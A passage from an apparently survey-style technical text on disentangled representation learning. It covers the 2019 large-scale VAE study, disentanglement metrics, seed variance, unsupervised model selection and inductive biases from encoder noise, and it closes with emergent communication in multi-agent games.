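With shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and $T$ set to 0.05, the probability of the right answer rises to about 0.99. When *rouge* replaced *red* after 50,000 rounds in simulations, this receiver lost about half a bit, compared with almost one bit for the standard receiver.

The "generalist" receiver keeps records for single signals and for combinations, and uses all of them to estimate how signals and outfits go together. It learns to communicate as reliably as the standard receiver and needs no softmax. But how much information it loses when *rouge* is introduced depends on a rule that the modeler has to choose. It loses almost a whole bit, like the standard receiver, if it starts with equal counts for every combination that includes the new word, but only about half a bit if it treats the new word as independent of what it has already learned.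 Freeborn regards this choice as a useful flexibility, but it is also an inductive bias that the generalist's records alone do not supply.

Freeborn considers the objection that these receivers have the solution built in, and replies that they are more general learners than the standard receiver, which the modeler had arbitrarily prevented from learning about single signals, and that they could also learn other ways of combining signals. This fairly answers whether a receiver can understand parts, but it doesn't address which parts the signals will have. The four outfits in the game are just four states, and the reward is all-or-nothing. If the outfits are equally common, all 24 codes are equally likely to develop, and in two-thirds of them one sender signals the equivalent of match, which separates the red dress and the blue suit from the other two outfits. A minimalist receiver can learn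 such a code just as easily, and it would lose the same half bit if one of the signals changed.

Other models give the agents more help. In 2020, Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms added "executive" agents that decide which senders should speak. Either an efficiency rule or a penalty for each signal steers each sender toward one property. In Steinert-Threlkeld's model from the same year, neural networks with an attention mechanism learn to use one signal to name a property and another to indicate whether they mean the object with the most or the least of it. The second signal modifies the first, which goes beyond the independent symbols of Theorem 2.

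Franke's own proposal, from 2014, changes how the agents learn. When a signal succeeds, the agents also reinforce similar signals for similar states, so what they learn about *red* in one message carries over to others. Freeborn points out that the modeler has to supply the measure of similarity, and much of the result depends on it. If that measure counted a red dress as similar to a blue suit, the same learning rule would favor a signal that groups those two outfits together.

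## The 2019 training study of 12,000 image models

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods find the true factors on the kinds of images researchers use. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the same 2019 paper by training thousands of models on images whose factors they knew. They also asked whether someone who didn't know the factors could tell the good models from the bad ones.

### Six methods, one network

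Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for every combination of six methods, six penalty strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. Training them all would take a single graphics processor about two and a half years. Every model had the same convolutional network with ten coordinates, the same optimizer, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. The team settled this design in advance, so the results could not influence which settings it tried.

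Four of the data sets were standard benchmarks. dSprites contains flat white shapes on a black background, Cars3D contains computer-rendered cars, Shapes3D contains computer-rendered simple rooms, and SmallNORB contains photographs of toys. The team made the other three from dSprites by coloring the shapes at random, filling the background with noise, or placing the shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

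All six methods are VAEs with a modified penalty. The β-VAE multiplies the divergence from the prior by β, which here ranged from 1, an ordinary VAE, to 16. AnnealedVAE pulls the divergence toward a target $C$ by subtracting

$$\gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) - C\big|$$

from the reconstruction term. The target starts at zero and rises during training, so the code can carry more and more information. The hope is that the network will learn one factor at a time, beginning with the one that improves reconstruction the most.

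FactorVAE and β-TCVAE keep the ordinary VAE objective and add a penalty on total correlation,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes across all images. This is zero when the coordinates are independent. It is hard to compute exactly, and the two methods differ in how they estimate it. FactorVAE trains a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates come from different images, while β-TCVAE uses a formula based on the current batch.

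The two versions of DIP-VAE instead use a penalty that pushes the covariance between any two coordinates toward 0 and the variance of each toward 1. DIP-VAE-I applies this penalty to the means that the encoder outputs, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the noisy values drawn around those means.

### Six scores for the same encoding

The team scored every model with six metrics, all of which require the true factors. The table shows what each metric measures and how it would score the entangled encoding of the four colored shapes. In that encoding, the first coordinate gives the shape, and the second is 0 for the red square and the green circle.

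| Metric | What it measures | Score of the entangled encoding |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | how well a linear classifier can tell which factor two images share from the differences between their codes | 1 |
| FactorVAE | how well the coordinate that varies least across a batch indicates which factor the whole batch shares | 0.75 |
| MIG | how much more the best coordinate tells about a factor than the second-best does | 0.5 |
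| Modularity | whether each coordinate carries information about only one factor | 1 |
| DCI Disentanglement | whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor | 0.31 |
| SAP | how much more accurately the best coordinate predicts a factor than the second-best does | 0.25, out of a possible 0.5 here |

These figures assume that the objects are equally common, that FactorVAE breaks ties at random, and that the decision trees behind DCI use both coordinates equally to predict color. Modularity ignores the second coordinate, which carries no information about either factor by itself.

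The perfect BetaVAE score comes from a flaw in that metric. The first coordinates of two images are equal if the images share a shape and different if they share only a color, so the classifier can always identify the shared factor, even though no coordinate gives the color. Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE metric in 2018 partly to fix this flaw.

The metrics agreed better on the trained models than on this example. All except Modularity were strongly correlated on dSprites and its colored and *Scream* versions, and mildly correlated on the other data sets.

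In the study's longer 2020 journal version, Locatello and colleagues found that the metrics measure different properties. MIG and SAP penalize a factor that is spread over several coordinates, but not a coordinate that mixes several factors. DCI Disentanglement does the reverse. An encoding that numbers the four objects from 0 to 3 in one coordinate and leaves the other blank would get a perfect MIG of 1 and a DCI score of 0.

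This difference also affected the scores of trained models. Two models looked about equally well disentangled when the team varied one coordinate at a time and inspected the resulting images. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the other had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on which metric a study uses.

### Uncorrelated samples, correlated means

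After training a VAE, people usually discard the noise in its coordinates and use the means as the representation. Most of the six methods try to make the noisy samples independent. In the study, they largely succeeded in making the samples uncorrelated, but the means often remained correlated.

Both can be true because the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. Adding it increases the variance of each coordinate but not the covariance between them:

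$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\big].$$

Suppose the means of two coordinates each have a variance of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.8, so their covariance is 0.08. If the noise adds a variance of 0.9 to each coordinate, the samples have a variance of 1, matching the prior, and a correlation of only 0.08. A method that penalizes correlation between samples would therefore give this encoder almost no penalty.

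For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty reduced the total correlation of the samples on every data set but substantially increased that of the means. The increase was milder for FactorVAE's means. DIP-VAE-I kept the correlation between means low because it penalizes that correlation directly. But Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting a Gaussian to the codes, which detects only linear dependence. When they measured the mutual information between coordinates instead, they found that it rose for DIP-VAE-I as the penalty grew.

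The theorem had already shown that independent coordinates need not be disentangled. The study also found that the methods often failed to produce independent coordinates in the codes people would use.

### How much depends on the seed

The team measured how much method, penalty strength and random seed affected each model's score. Method alone explained 37 percent of the variance in scores, averaged over data sets and metrics. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent came from the random seed, which caused runs with identical settings to score differently. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

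Noise in the metrics probably explains little of this remainder. The journal version computed the scores twice for the same models, using 10,000 examples each time, and got similar results.

The results behind the averages differ widely between data sets. Averaged over the six metrics, the seed accounted for about 17 percent of the variance on SmallNORB but 68 percent on the noisy version of dSprites. The method alone explained 89 percent of the variance in BetaVAE scores on the *Scream* images and 1 percent on Cars3D.

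The journal version added MPI3D, a set of real photographs of a robot arm, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models. It also added a seventh metric, the interventional robustness score, which measures how much a code changes when other factors change. The text still gives 37 and 59 percent, but its expanded table averages about 43 and 64 percent. Much of the increase comes from the new metric, on which method and strength together explain about 90 percent of the variance. Without that metric, the seed accounted for about 31 percent on the robot photographs, somewhat less than in the original study.

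Locatello and colleagues concluded that random seeds and settings seem to matter more than the choice of method. This conclusion applies to six closely related methods that use the same network architecture. If the study had included a very different method, or a narrower range of regularization strengths, the choice of method would probably have explained a larger share of the variation in scores.

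More recent results support this reading. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, a 2025 paper, ran each method with ten seeds. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE both averaged a DCI score of 0.61, with spreads across seeds of 0.08 and 0.11, so the seed mattered far more than the choice between the two. The paper's own method averaged 0.84 with a spread of 0.11, a clear improvement despite the variation. On Cars3D, however, it scored 0.88 on the FactorVAE metric while FactorVAE scored 0.91, a gap smaller than either method's variation across seeds.

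### Three ways to choose without labels

Since results varied so much, a user would need some way to pick a good model. Locatello and colleagues argued against using the disentanglement metrics for this, because computing them requires labels. Anyone who has enough labels to compute the metrics could use those labels in training, and should then compare the result with supervised methods. Reporting a high score from one setting and one seed is also not enough, since it shows that a good model exists but not how to find it.

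No rule of thumb worked for choosing a method or penalty strength, because no method was consistently best and none had a penalty strength that worked well everywhere. Quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior, the full training objective and total correlation, correlated somewhat with disentanglement, but not consistently.

The third idea was to find good settings on a labeled data set and reuse them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, the team found the setting with the highest score for one seed, metric and data set, then compared it with a randomly chosen model, using a different seed. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well.

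| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

One random choice would do at least as well as another slightly more than half the time, so 54.9 percent is barely an improvement. The 80.7 percent is much better, but it requires labels for that data set. The journal version's figures are similar, at 81.9 percent when neither changed, 59.6 percent for a new data set and 52.7 percent when both changed.

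Settings did transfer well between dSprites and its colored version, whose images are nearly the same. But even with perfect settings, results would still differ between random seeds. In their 2020 commentary for practitioners, Locatello and colleagues therefore treated choosing a method, its settings and a finished run as three separate problems, and reported no way to choose a run without labels.

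### Why this is a separate problem from the theorem

The theorem and the failed attempts at model selection are easy to confuse. For example, *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper on learning causal factors, credits the 2019 study with showing that consistent model selection is theoretically impossible without labels or specific inductive biases.

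This is correct if "consistent" means guaranteed for every process that could have produced the data. Like a learner, a selection rule that uses only pictures cannot distinguish the two disc programs.

But the theorem doesn't determine what happens on Cars3D or Shapes3D. The factors in those datasets are fixed, and reconstruction error could have identified the best run every time without contradicting the theorem. Its failure to do so is an experimental result about a few particular scores. Selection can be difficult even when the factors are identifiable, because training may get stuck in a poor solution and the available scores may not detect it.

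Another reason the study does not directly test the theorem is that the theorem concerns continuous factors, whereas the factors in these data sets are discrete and uniformly distributed. The reshuffling argument that Kuciński and colleagues later made for messages fits such data more closely.

### What the study left out

The team tried only six strengths per method and did not add more after seeing the results, because doing so would have biased the comparison. Some methods might have done better with other strengths. For example, Higgins and colleagues had used a β of 250 for celebrity faces, while the study's maximum was 16. The team also used batches of 64 images, smaller than the 2,048 originally used for β-TCVAE and the 400 for DIP-VAE. However, Chen and colleagues had found that batch size made little difference to β-TCVAE.

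Locatello and colleagues also note that they did not vary the network's architecture, the number of coordinates or the optimizer. Most of the images were synthetic, and every data set had a few independent factors with all values equally common. Real photographs have many more factors, which are often related. It is unclear whether these differences would make seeds matter more or less, but they give little reason to expect that choosing a model would be easier.

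The models trained on fresh samples from the known process, so overfitting to a small set of images does not explain their poor results.

### Ranking models by agreement between seeds

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) replied most directly in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled models resemble one another, while entangled models each differ. They adapted this assumption from the opening line of *Anna Karenina* and based it on Rolínek and colleagues' analysis of why VAEs tend to converge on the same encoding.

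To apply UDR, a user trains several models with the same settings but different seeds and compares them in pairs. For each pair, a table $R(a,b)$ records how similar coordinate $a$ of one model is to coordinate $b$ of the other, ignoring sign. The pair's score is

$$\frac{1}{d_a+d_b}\left[\sum_b \frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_a \frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right],$$

where the sums cover only coordinates that carry information, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ count them. A model's final score is the median over its pairs.

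Suppose two models have two coordinates each. If both encode the same factors, perhaps in a different order, each coordinate matches one coordinate of the other model perfectly and has zero similarity to the remaining one, so the score is 1. If one model's code is the other's rotated by 45 degrees, all four similarities are about 0.71, and the score falls to 0.35.

Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, reusing models and scores from the 2019 study for dSprites and Shapes3D. The rank correlation between UDR and four label-based metrics averaged 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. This was nearly as high as the label-based metrics' average correlation with one another, which was 0.67. In one test, UDR's correlation with the BetaVAE metric was 0.51 with only five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45.

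UDR's correlation of about 0.6 is considerably higher than those of the label-free scores in the 2019 study. This makes UDR useful for narrowing down settings, but the correlation is still too weak to choose a single run reliably. It also varied by method and data set. For β-TCVAE, UDR's correlation with MIG within a single setting was 0.40 on dSprites and 0.81 on Shapes3D.

Duan and colleagues describe two limitations of UDR. It cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model's representation resembles the good one's. It also doesn't penalize models that miss some factors, and these often score higher than models that capture all of them. Using UDR also requires training many models to choose one.

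Agreement between runs shows that a method consistently produces the same representation, but that representation may not be the correct one. Suppose every run on the disc pictures outputs position and brightness. UDR would give all of them a perfect score even if the program with the alternative pair had made the pictures.

Duan and colleagues respond that there may be no single correct set of factors. Color, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a metric based on only one description gives a lower score to a model that learns the other. They therefore count a model as disentangled if it recovers the independent factors of any plausible process. This is reasonable for color, but the disc's alternative pair would also qualify if it counted as plausible. The definition avoids the theorem by no longer requiring one particular set of factors,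 so it won't satisfy a user who needs position and brightness.

### A hundred labels

Members of the original team instead asked how many labels a user would need. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four of the data sets. In one part of the study, they trained 23,040 models without labels, then used either 100 or 1,000 labeled images to choose among them. One hundred images make up 0.5 percent of Cars3D and 0.01 percent of dSprites.

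With only 100 labeled images, MIG and DCI Disentanglement ranked the models in much the same order as most of the metrics did with 10,000. SAP was less reliable, partly because it requires training a classifier for each factor. On Cars3D, one factor, the type of car, has 183 possible values, which is more than the number of labeled images. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics could not be used because they require images generated on demand with one factor held constant.

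The labels didn't need to be exact. Selection worked about as well when the team grouped each factor's values into at most five bins, and only slightly worse when each label had a 10 percent chance of being random. Labeling just two of the factors made selection worse than either of these changes, though the rankings still correlated well with the full metrics. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labeling more factors roughly instead of fewer factors precisely.

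The researchers also tried using the labels in training. They added a term that rewards the first coordinate for predicting the first factor, the second for predicting the second, and so on, and kept a tenth of the labels for choosing among the trained models. With 100 exact labels, this beat using the labels only to choose among models in 70.5 percent of trials. That share fell to 64.8 percent with binned labels and 67.5 percent with noisy ones, and the advantage disappeared when only two factors had labels. Training on the labels alone, without the unlabeled images, did worse than either approach.

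The theorem does not apply here, because the learner sees some values of the factors as well as the pictures. These labels can rule out the alternative pair for the disc, much as pairs of pictures can.

People can label a hundred examples with little effort when they can see the factors and agree on what to call them, but nobody can label data that people cannot interpret. Estimates from so few examples are also less reliable. In the journal version of the 2019 study, when each metric was computed twice, most gave noticeably less consistent rankings with 100 examples than with 10,000. Locatello and colleagues point out, however, that researchers who pick models by looking at the images are already using human supervision, without recording how much.

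### Selection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use labels, when they have them, to select models. *L-VAE* (2025) introduces a VAE that learns the weight β during training, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The paper still selects the batch size, learning rate and number of training steps by the highest BetaVAE score, both for its own method and for its competitors. The 2025 paper on causal factors calls label-free selection a "significant open problem" and uses the true factors to tune every model on its synthetic data. It calls this "oracle validation" and uses it to compare the methods at their best, rather than to show what a user without labels could expect.

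*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies a version of UDR beyond images, using it to choose settings for autoencoders trained on the internal activity of language models, where no list of true factors exists. It measures agreement between seeds with the mean correlation coefficient and also checks reconstruction error, which can jump at settings where agreement remains acceptable.

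Results also continue to depend on settings. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) adds a constraint that raises the entropy of each coordinate so that it can carry more information. On dSprites, the best configuration lowered reconstruction error by 38 percent, but the reduction varied across configurations. The method's FactorVAE score of 0.891 was the highest among the β-VAE variants, but computing that score requires the true factors.

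Astronomers face the problem without knowing the true factors. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) trains β-VAEs on telescope images and chooses β partly by eye. It also compares the divergence from the prior with the average amount of noise in the code at different values of β. For one data set, the two curves crossed at a β of about 2.3. The crossing point indicates a balance between compressing the images and keeping the code informative, but a rotated code that mixes the factors could have the same balance.

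## Where the useful bias comes from in image models

Some of the VAEs in the 2019 study separated the true factors well, although their round Gaussian prior does not favor the true axes over rotated ones that mix the factors. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) traced the preference for particular axes to the noise that the encoder adds.

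### How the noise breaks the symmetry

Rolínek and colleagues first proved that the objective has no preferred axes if the encoder can add any kind of Gaussian noise. If the encoder rotates all the codes, including their noise, and the decoder undoes the rotation before drawing the image, the reconstructions stay the same. The divergence from the prior also stays the same, because the prior is the same in every direction, so every rotation gets the same score.

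An actual VAE is more restricted because its noise is independent across coordinates. Designers chose this form because it takes little compute, but it makes some rotations score better than others.

Suppose that raising the position coordinate by one unit changes the picture by 4 units, while raising the brightness coordinate by one unit changes it by 1 unit, at right angles to the first change. Noise with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ then adds an expected squared error of

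$$16\,\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$$

to the reconstruction. The encoder can't simply make the noise tiny, because the divergence term penalizes precision. For precise coordinates, the noise affects this penalty almost entirely through $-\ln(\sigma_1\sigma_2)$, so encoders with the same product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ incur nearly the same penalty. If the product is 0.01, the smallest possible error is 0.08, which the encoder reaches with $\sigma_1 = 0.05$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.2$. It is more precise about position, where a mistake changes the picture more.

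If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate blends position and brightness, and the error becomes $8.5\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$. With the same product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$, this is at least 0.17, more than twice as much. The rotated encoder could keep the error at 0.08 only if the noise in its two coordinates had a correlation of 0.88. A VAE can't produce correlated noise, so the symmetry between the two codes breaks.

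In general, let $J_i$ be the change in the picture per unit of coordinate $i$. Then

$$\|J_1\|^2\sigma_1^2 + \|J_2\|^2\sigma_2^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\,\|J_1\|\,\|J_2\|,$$

so the smallest error depends on the product of the two lengths. Rotating the code changes the lengths but not the area of the parallelogram that $J_1$ and $J_2$ span. For a given area, the product of the lengths is smallest when the sides are perpendicular. Training therefore favors decoders whose coordinates change the picture in perpendicular directions.

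Real decoders are nonlinear, but the noise is small, so the same reasoning applies approximately around each image. Rolínek and colleagues proved that at every optimum of a simplified training problem, small changes to different coordinates alter each image in perpendicular directions. The simplified problem keeps the noiseless reconstructions fixed, treats the decoder as linear near each code, and assumes that every coordinate is either precise or pure noise. In their experiments, the divergence computed under this last assumption stayed within 3 percent of the true value for more than 90 percent of training.

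A VAE does something similar to principal component analysis (PCA), but separately around each image. PCA finds the direction in which data vary most, then the most variable direction perpendicular to it, and so on.

The argument doesn't cover factors with equally strong effects. If position and brightness both changed the picture by 4 units, so would any rotated pair of coordinates, and the smallest error would be 0.32 for every rotation. Moving a round disc one pixel sideways changes the picture as much as moving it one pixel up, so this mechanism alone doesn't favor horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones.

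### Removing the independent noise

If independent noise is responsible, a β-VAE whose encoder can correlate its noise should do worse. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites with a score adapted from MIG. The ordinary β-VAE averaged 0.33, the version with correlated noise 0.12, and an autoencoder without noise 0.09. They also measured how far each decoder was from having perpendicular effects. The distance was 0.76 for the ordinary β-VAE, 1.73 for the version with correlated noise, and 1.86 for a random decoder. Among runs of the same β-VAE, those closer to perpendicular tended to score higher.

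*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* reports a similar test with even more flexible noise. Over ten seeds, the β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on Shapes3D. The change kept the pressure toward independent coordinates and should have made the prior easier to match, so scores should have risen if independence produced disentanglement. The paper also points out that normalizing flows have the same pressure toward independence but don't usually disentangle the factors.

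Independent noise does not guarantee success, however, as the variation between seeds in the 2019 study showed. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, offers an explanation based on an exact condition for the best Gaussian noise:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^{T}J - (x - d(z))^{T}H\big].$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the encoder's noise, $d(z)$ is the decoder's output, $s^2$ is the variance the decoder assumes for pixel errors, and $J$ and $H$ contain the decoder's first and second derivatives. Independent noise makes the left side diagonal. This encourages $J^TJ$ to be diagonal too, which would mean that changes to different latent variables move the output in perpendicular directions. But the condition applies only to the two terms together, averaged over the noise. Their off-diagonal entries can cancel, so a decoder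 can satisfy the condition even if these directions are not perpendicular everywhere.

Allen also uses this condition to explain why a larger β helps. A larger β widens the noise, so the condition covers a larger region around each code. On dSprites, disentanglement broadly rose with β when the noise was independent but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated.

### Altering the images while keeping the factors

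The encoder's noise explains why VAEs favor perpendicular directions that account for much of the variation, but not why those directions should correspond to shape, color or position. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021), Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius proposed that the directions happen to match these factors in the standard data sets. To test this, they slightly changed the images in dSprites and Shapes3D, altering the local correlations but preserving every factor.

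They first trained β-VAEs with several seeds and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. The low-scoring run gave them an entangled code that a β-VAE could learn. On Shapes3D, such runs mixed wall color and orientation across two coordinates in much the same way each time. Direction from the center of the plane formed by these coordinates encoded color, and distance from the center encoded orientation.

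Next, they trained a network that takes an image's true factors $w$ and outputs a faint pattern $m(w)$ to add to the image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, m(w).$$

Each entry of $m$ lies between −1 and 1. For pixel values from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 for dSprites and 0.175 for Shapes3D. The patterns were trained to make the altered images easier to reconstruct from the entangled run's codes and harder from the disentangled run's codes. Both encoders stayed fixed and still received the original images, while the decoders adapted to the altered ones.

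With the disc, such a pattern might be a faint texture that changes with a blend of position and brightness. Position and brightness fully determine the texture, so it adds no new factor. But it makes the picture vary more along the blended direction, so giving the blend its own coordinate improves a VAE's objective more than it would without the texture. The 2019 theorem instead keeps the pictures the same and changes the factors.

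Finally, Zietlow and colleagues trained new models on the altered images and, as a control, on images with random pixel noise of the same maximum size. Two of the methods, SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), learn from sequences of images. SlowVAE assumes that few factors change much from one image to the next. PCL, which is not a VAE, trains a classifier to recognize the true order in time. The table shows the average MIG over ten seeds.

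| Method | dSprites: original | altered | random noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

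The effect is clearest on Shapes3D. All four VAEs lost more than half their score on the altered images, while random noise didn't lower their scores. The β-VAE's score fell almost to 0.06, the score of an ordinary autoencoder. Changing the penalty strengths didn't help much, except at strengths so high that the models stopped encoding some factors.

The evidence from dSprites is weaker because random noise also lowered the VAEs' scores. FactorVAE even did worse with random noise than with the designed patterns. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides the weaker factors, such as orientation, in these simple images. The size of the effect also depends on the metric. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's DCI score fell from 0.73 to 0.43 with the designed patterns, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.56.

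PCL's results show that the altered images still contained enough information to find the factors, at least for a method that uses the images' order in time. SlowVAE also uses sequences, and its model has an identifiability proof, yet its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Its earlier success apparently depended on the same local structure that the other VAEs relied on.

The VAEs therefore succeeded on these data sets because the method happened to match the data. Designers had made the encoder's noise independent for convenience, and this choice suited the factors in the standard images. A small change to the images removed the match, which illustrates why Locatello and colleagues called for biases on both the method and the data. But Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design patterns that would make VAEs fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often VAEs would fail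 on ordinary images. Zietlow and colleagues also left open whether real data have the structure that helps VAEs.

### A hidden penalty in the VAE objective

Gresele and colleagues had proposed perpendicular effects as a way to recognize the true factors. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, showed that a VAE's objective already contains a penalty for departing from them. When the decoder assumes very little pixel noise and the encoder is the best possible one for that decoder, the objective approaches

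$$\log p(x) - \left(\sum_{k} \log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\right\| - \log|J|\right),$$

where $f$ is the decoder and $\log p(x)$ measures how well the model fits the image. The part in parentheses is zero when the effects are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In the example with position and brightness, it is zero for the original coordinates and $\ln(8.5/4)$, or about 0.75, for the rotated ones.

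The penalty arises because a VAE's objective is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$. The gap between the two measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from the ideal distribution for that decoder. If the coordinates' effects on the image are not perpendicular, the ideal distribution has correlated noise, so an encoder with independent noise can't match it and the gap remains.

Reizinger and colleagues tested VAEs on artificial data generated from three sources by an angle-preserving process. The VAEs recovered the sources better as the assumed pixel noise decreased, and worse when the researchers changed the process so that the sources' effects on the data were no longer perpendicular. They also trained a VAE on images of sprites that varied in position, color and size. In the best run, the correlations between learned and true factors were 0.996 and 0.989 for the two position coordinates,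 0.989 for color and 0.933 for size.

These images were a favorable case. The team left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because symmetric objects can look the same at different angles. Both are factors in dSprites. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that their VAEs succeeded because they chose data whose factors had nearly perpendicular effects, and that the data in the 2019 study presumably lacked this property.

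The theory also assumes that there are as many observed values as hidden factors, which is not true of images. It is unclear whether its low-noise limit matches how people train β-VAEs. Allen's condition does not need that limit, and Allen reports discrepancies in the 2022 paper. Perpendicular effects determine the factors only under further conditions, such as those of the 2026 orthogonality theorem.

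### Flows with an explicit penalty

Designers can also add the penalty directly instead of relying on a side effect of the noise. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, added it to a normalizing flow. To make the penalty practical to compute for images, they estimate the sum from the effect of one randomly chosen coordinate per image, so a training step takes only 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow. After training, they rank the coordinates by how much the image varies along each one, which is why they call the model an entropy-ordered flow.

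They trained the model on small color photographs of celebrities' faces and counted how many coordinates reappeared in runs with different seeds. Two runs shared 121 coordinates on average after 300 passes through the data and 154 after 500. Runs of the best VAEs shared about 16 of their 32 coordinates, and runs of ordinary flows shared none. Some of the features were easy to interpret, such as head pose and gaze direction.

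Agreement between runs does not prove that a representation is correct. Ordinary PCA shared about 650 coordinates between runs because it always finds the same main directions of variation. Galperin and Köthe explicitly aim for agreement between runs, since nobody knows the true process behind natural images. On data with known factors, the flow's advantage was less clear. With the penalty strength that worked best on faces, its MIG was 0.14 on dSprites and 0.15 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for β-TCVAE. Its DCI score on Shapes3D was higher, however, at 0.52 against 0.42.

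Galperin and Köthe also trained the flow on faces whose pixels they had shuffled in the same way for every image. After they reversed the shuffling, the features matched those from the original images. This shows that learning the features didn't require information about which pixels were neighbors. This test differs from the one by Zietlow and colleagues because a fixed rearrangement preserves all lengths and angles, so factors whose effects were perpendicular stay that way. Galperin and Köthe do not report results on data altered to favor an entangled code. Since the flow has a bias similar to a VAE's, it might also learn an entangled code from such data.

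### Codes made of symbols and values

Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, built in a different bias. A holographic reduced representation stores several pairs of symbols and values in one long vector:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{s}_1 \otimes \mathbf{v}_1 + \dots + \mathbf{s}_m \otimes \mathbf{v}_m.$$

Each symbol $\mathbf{s}_i$ is a fixed random vector, and circular convolution, written $\otimes$, binds it to a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. For pictures of chairs, one symbol might come to stand for the type of chair, with "sofa" as one of its values. To retrieve a value, the model combines $\mathbf{z}$ with an approximate inverse of the symbol, which gives the value plus noise from the other pairs. A small network reduces the noise, and the model then replaces the result with the closest vector from a learned list. The decoder reconstructs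 the image from the cleaned-up pairs.

Over five seeds on each of four data sets, the model's average DCI Disentanglement score was 0.67, compared with 0.31 for a β-VAE. But a VQ-VAE, which also chooses values from a learned list but doesn't bind them to symbols, scored 0.62. Most of the improvement over the β-VAE may therefore come from using discrete values. Binding seemed to help more on Shapes3D, where the new model scored 0.88 and the VQ-VAE 0.71, but on Falcor3D the VQ-VAE scored higher, 0.63 to 0.58.

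Velasquez Olivera and colleagues proved that, for a given image, the noise in different retrieved values becomes nearly independent as the vectors get longer. They also derived a limit on how much information the code can carry. They argue that the model uses this capacity best when it doesn't store the same information twice, and they call this a partial explanation of why the factors separate. The argument doesn't explain why the model should store color and shape rather than shape and match (the property of being a red square or a green circle), because either pair describes the four objects without repetition when they are equally common.

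When noise was added to the model's codes, its reconstructions held up about as well as the VQ-VAE's and much better than those of the other methods. The decoder can therefore cope with damaged codes, but the model had learned those codes from standard images. Whether it would still separate the factors after a change to the images' local correlations remains untested.

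## Experiments on whether agents develop compositional languages

The permutation argument shows that agents cannot learn from balanced data which features to name, but it does not predict which codes trained agents develop. By 2017, several research groups had reported that neural networks playing communication games invented languages people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) found that such languages were not the usual outcome. In its experiments, agents solved the task with codes people could not interpret, until the researchers limited the agents' vocabulary and memory.

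### Questions and answers about 64 objects

The game has 64 objects, which combine four colors, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. Two agents play, an answerer and a questioner. The answerer sees an object. The questioner does not, but has a task, such as finding the object's color and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names the two values. Each agent gains 1 point if both values are right and loses 10 otherwise.

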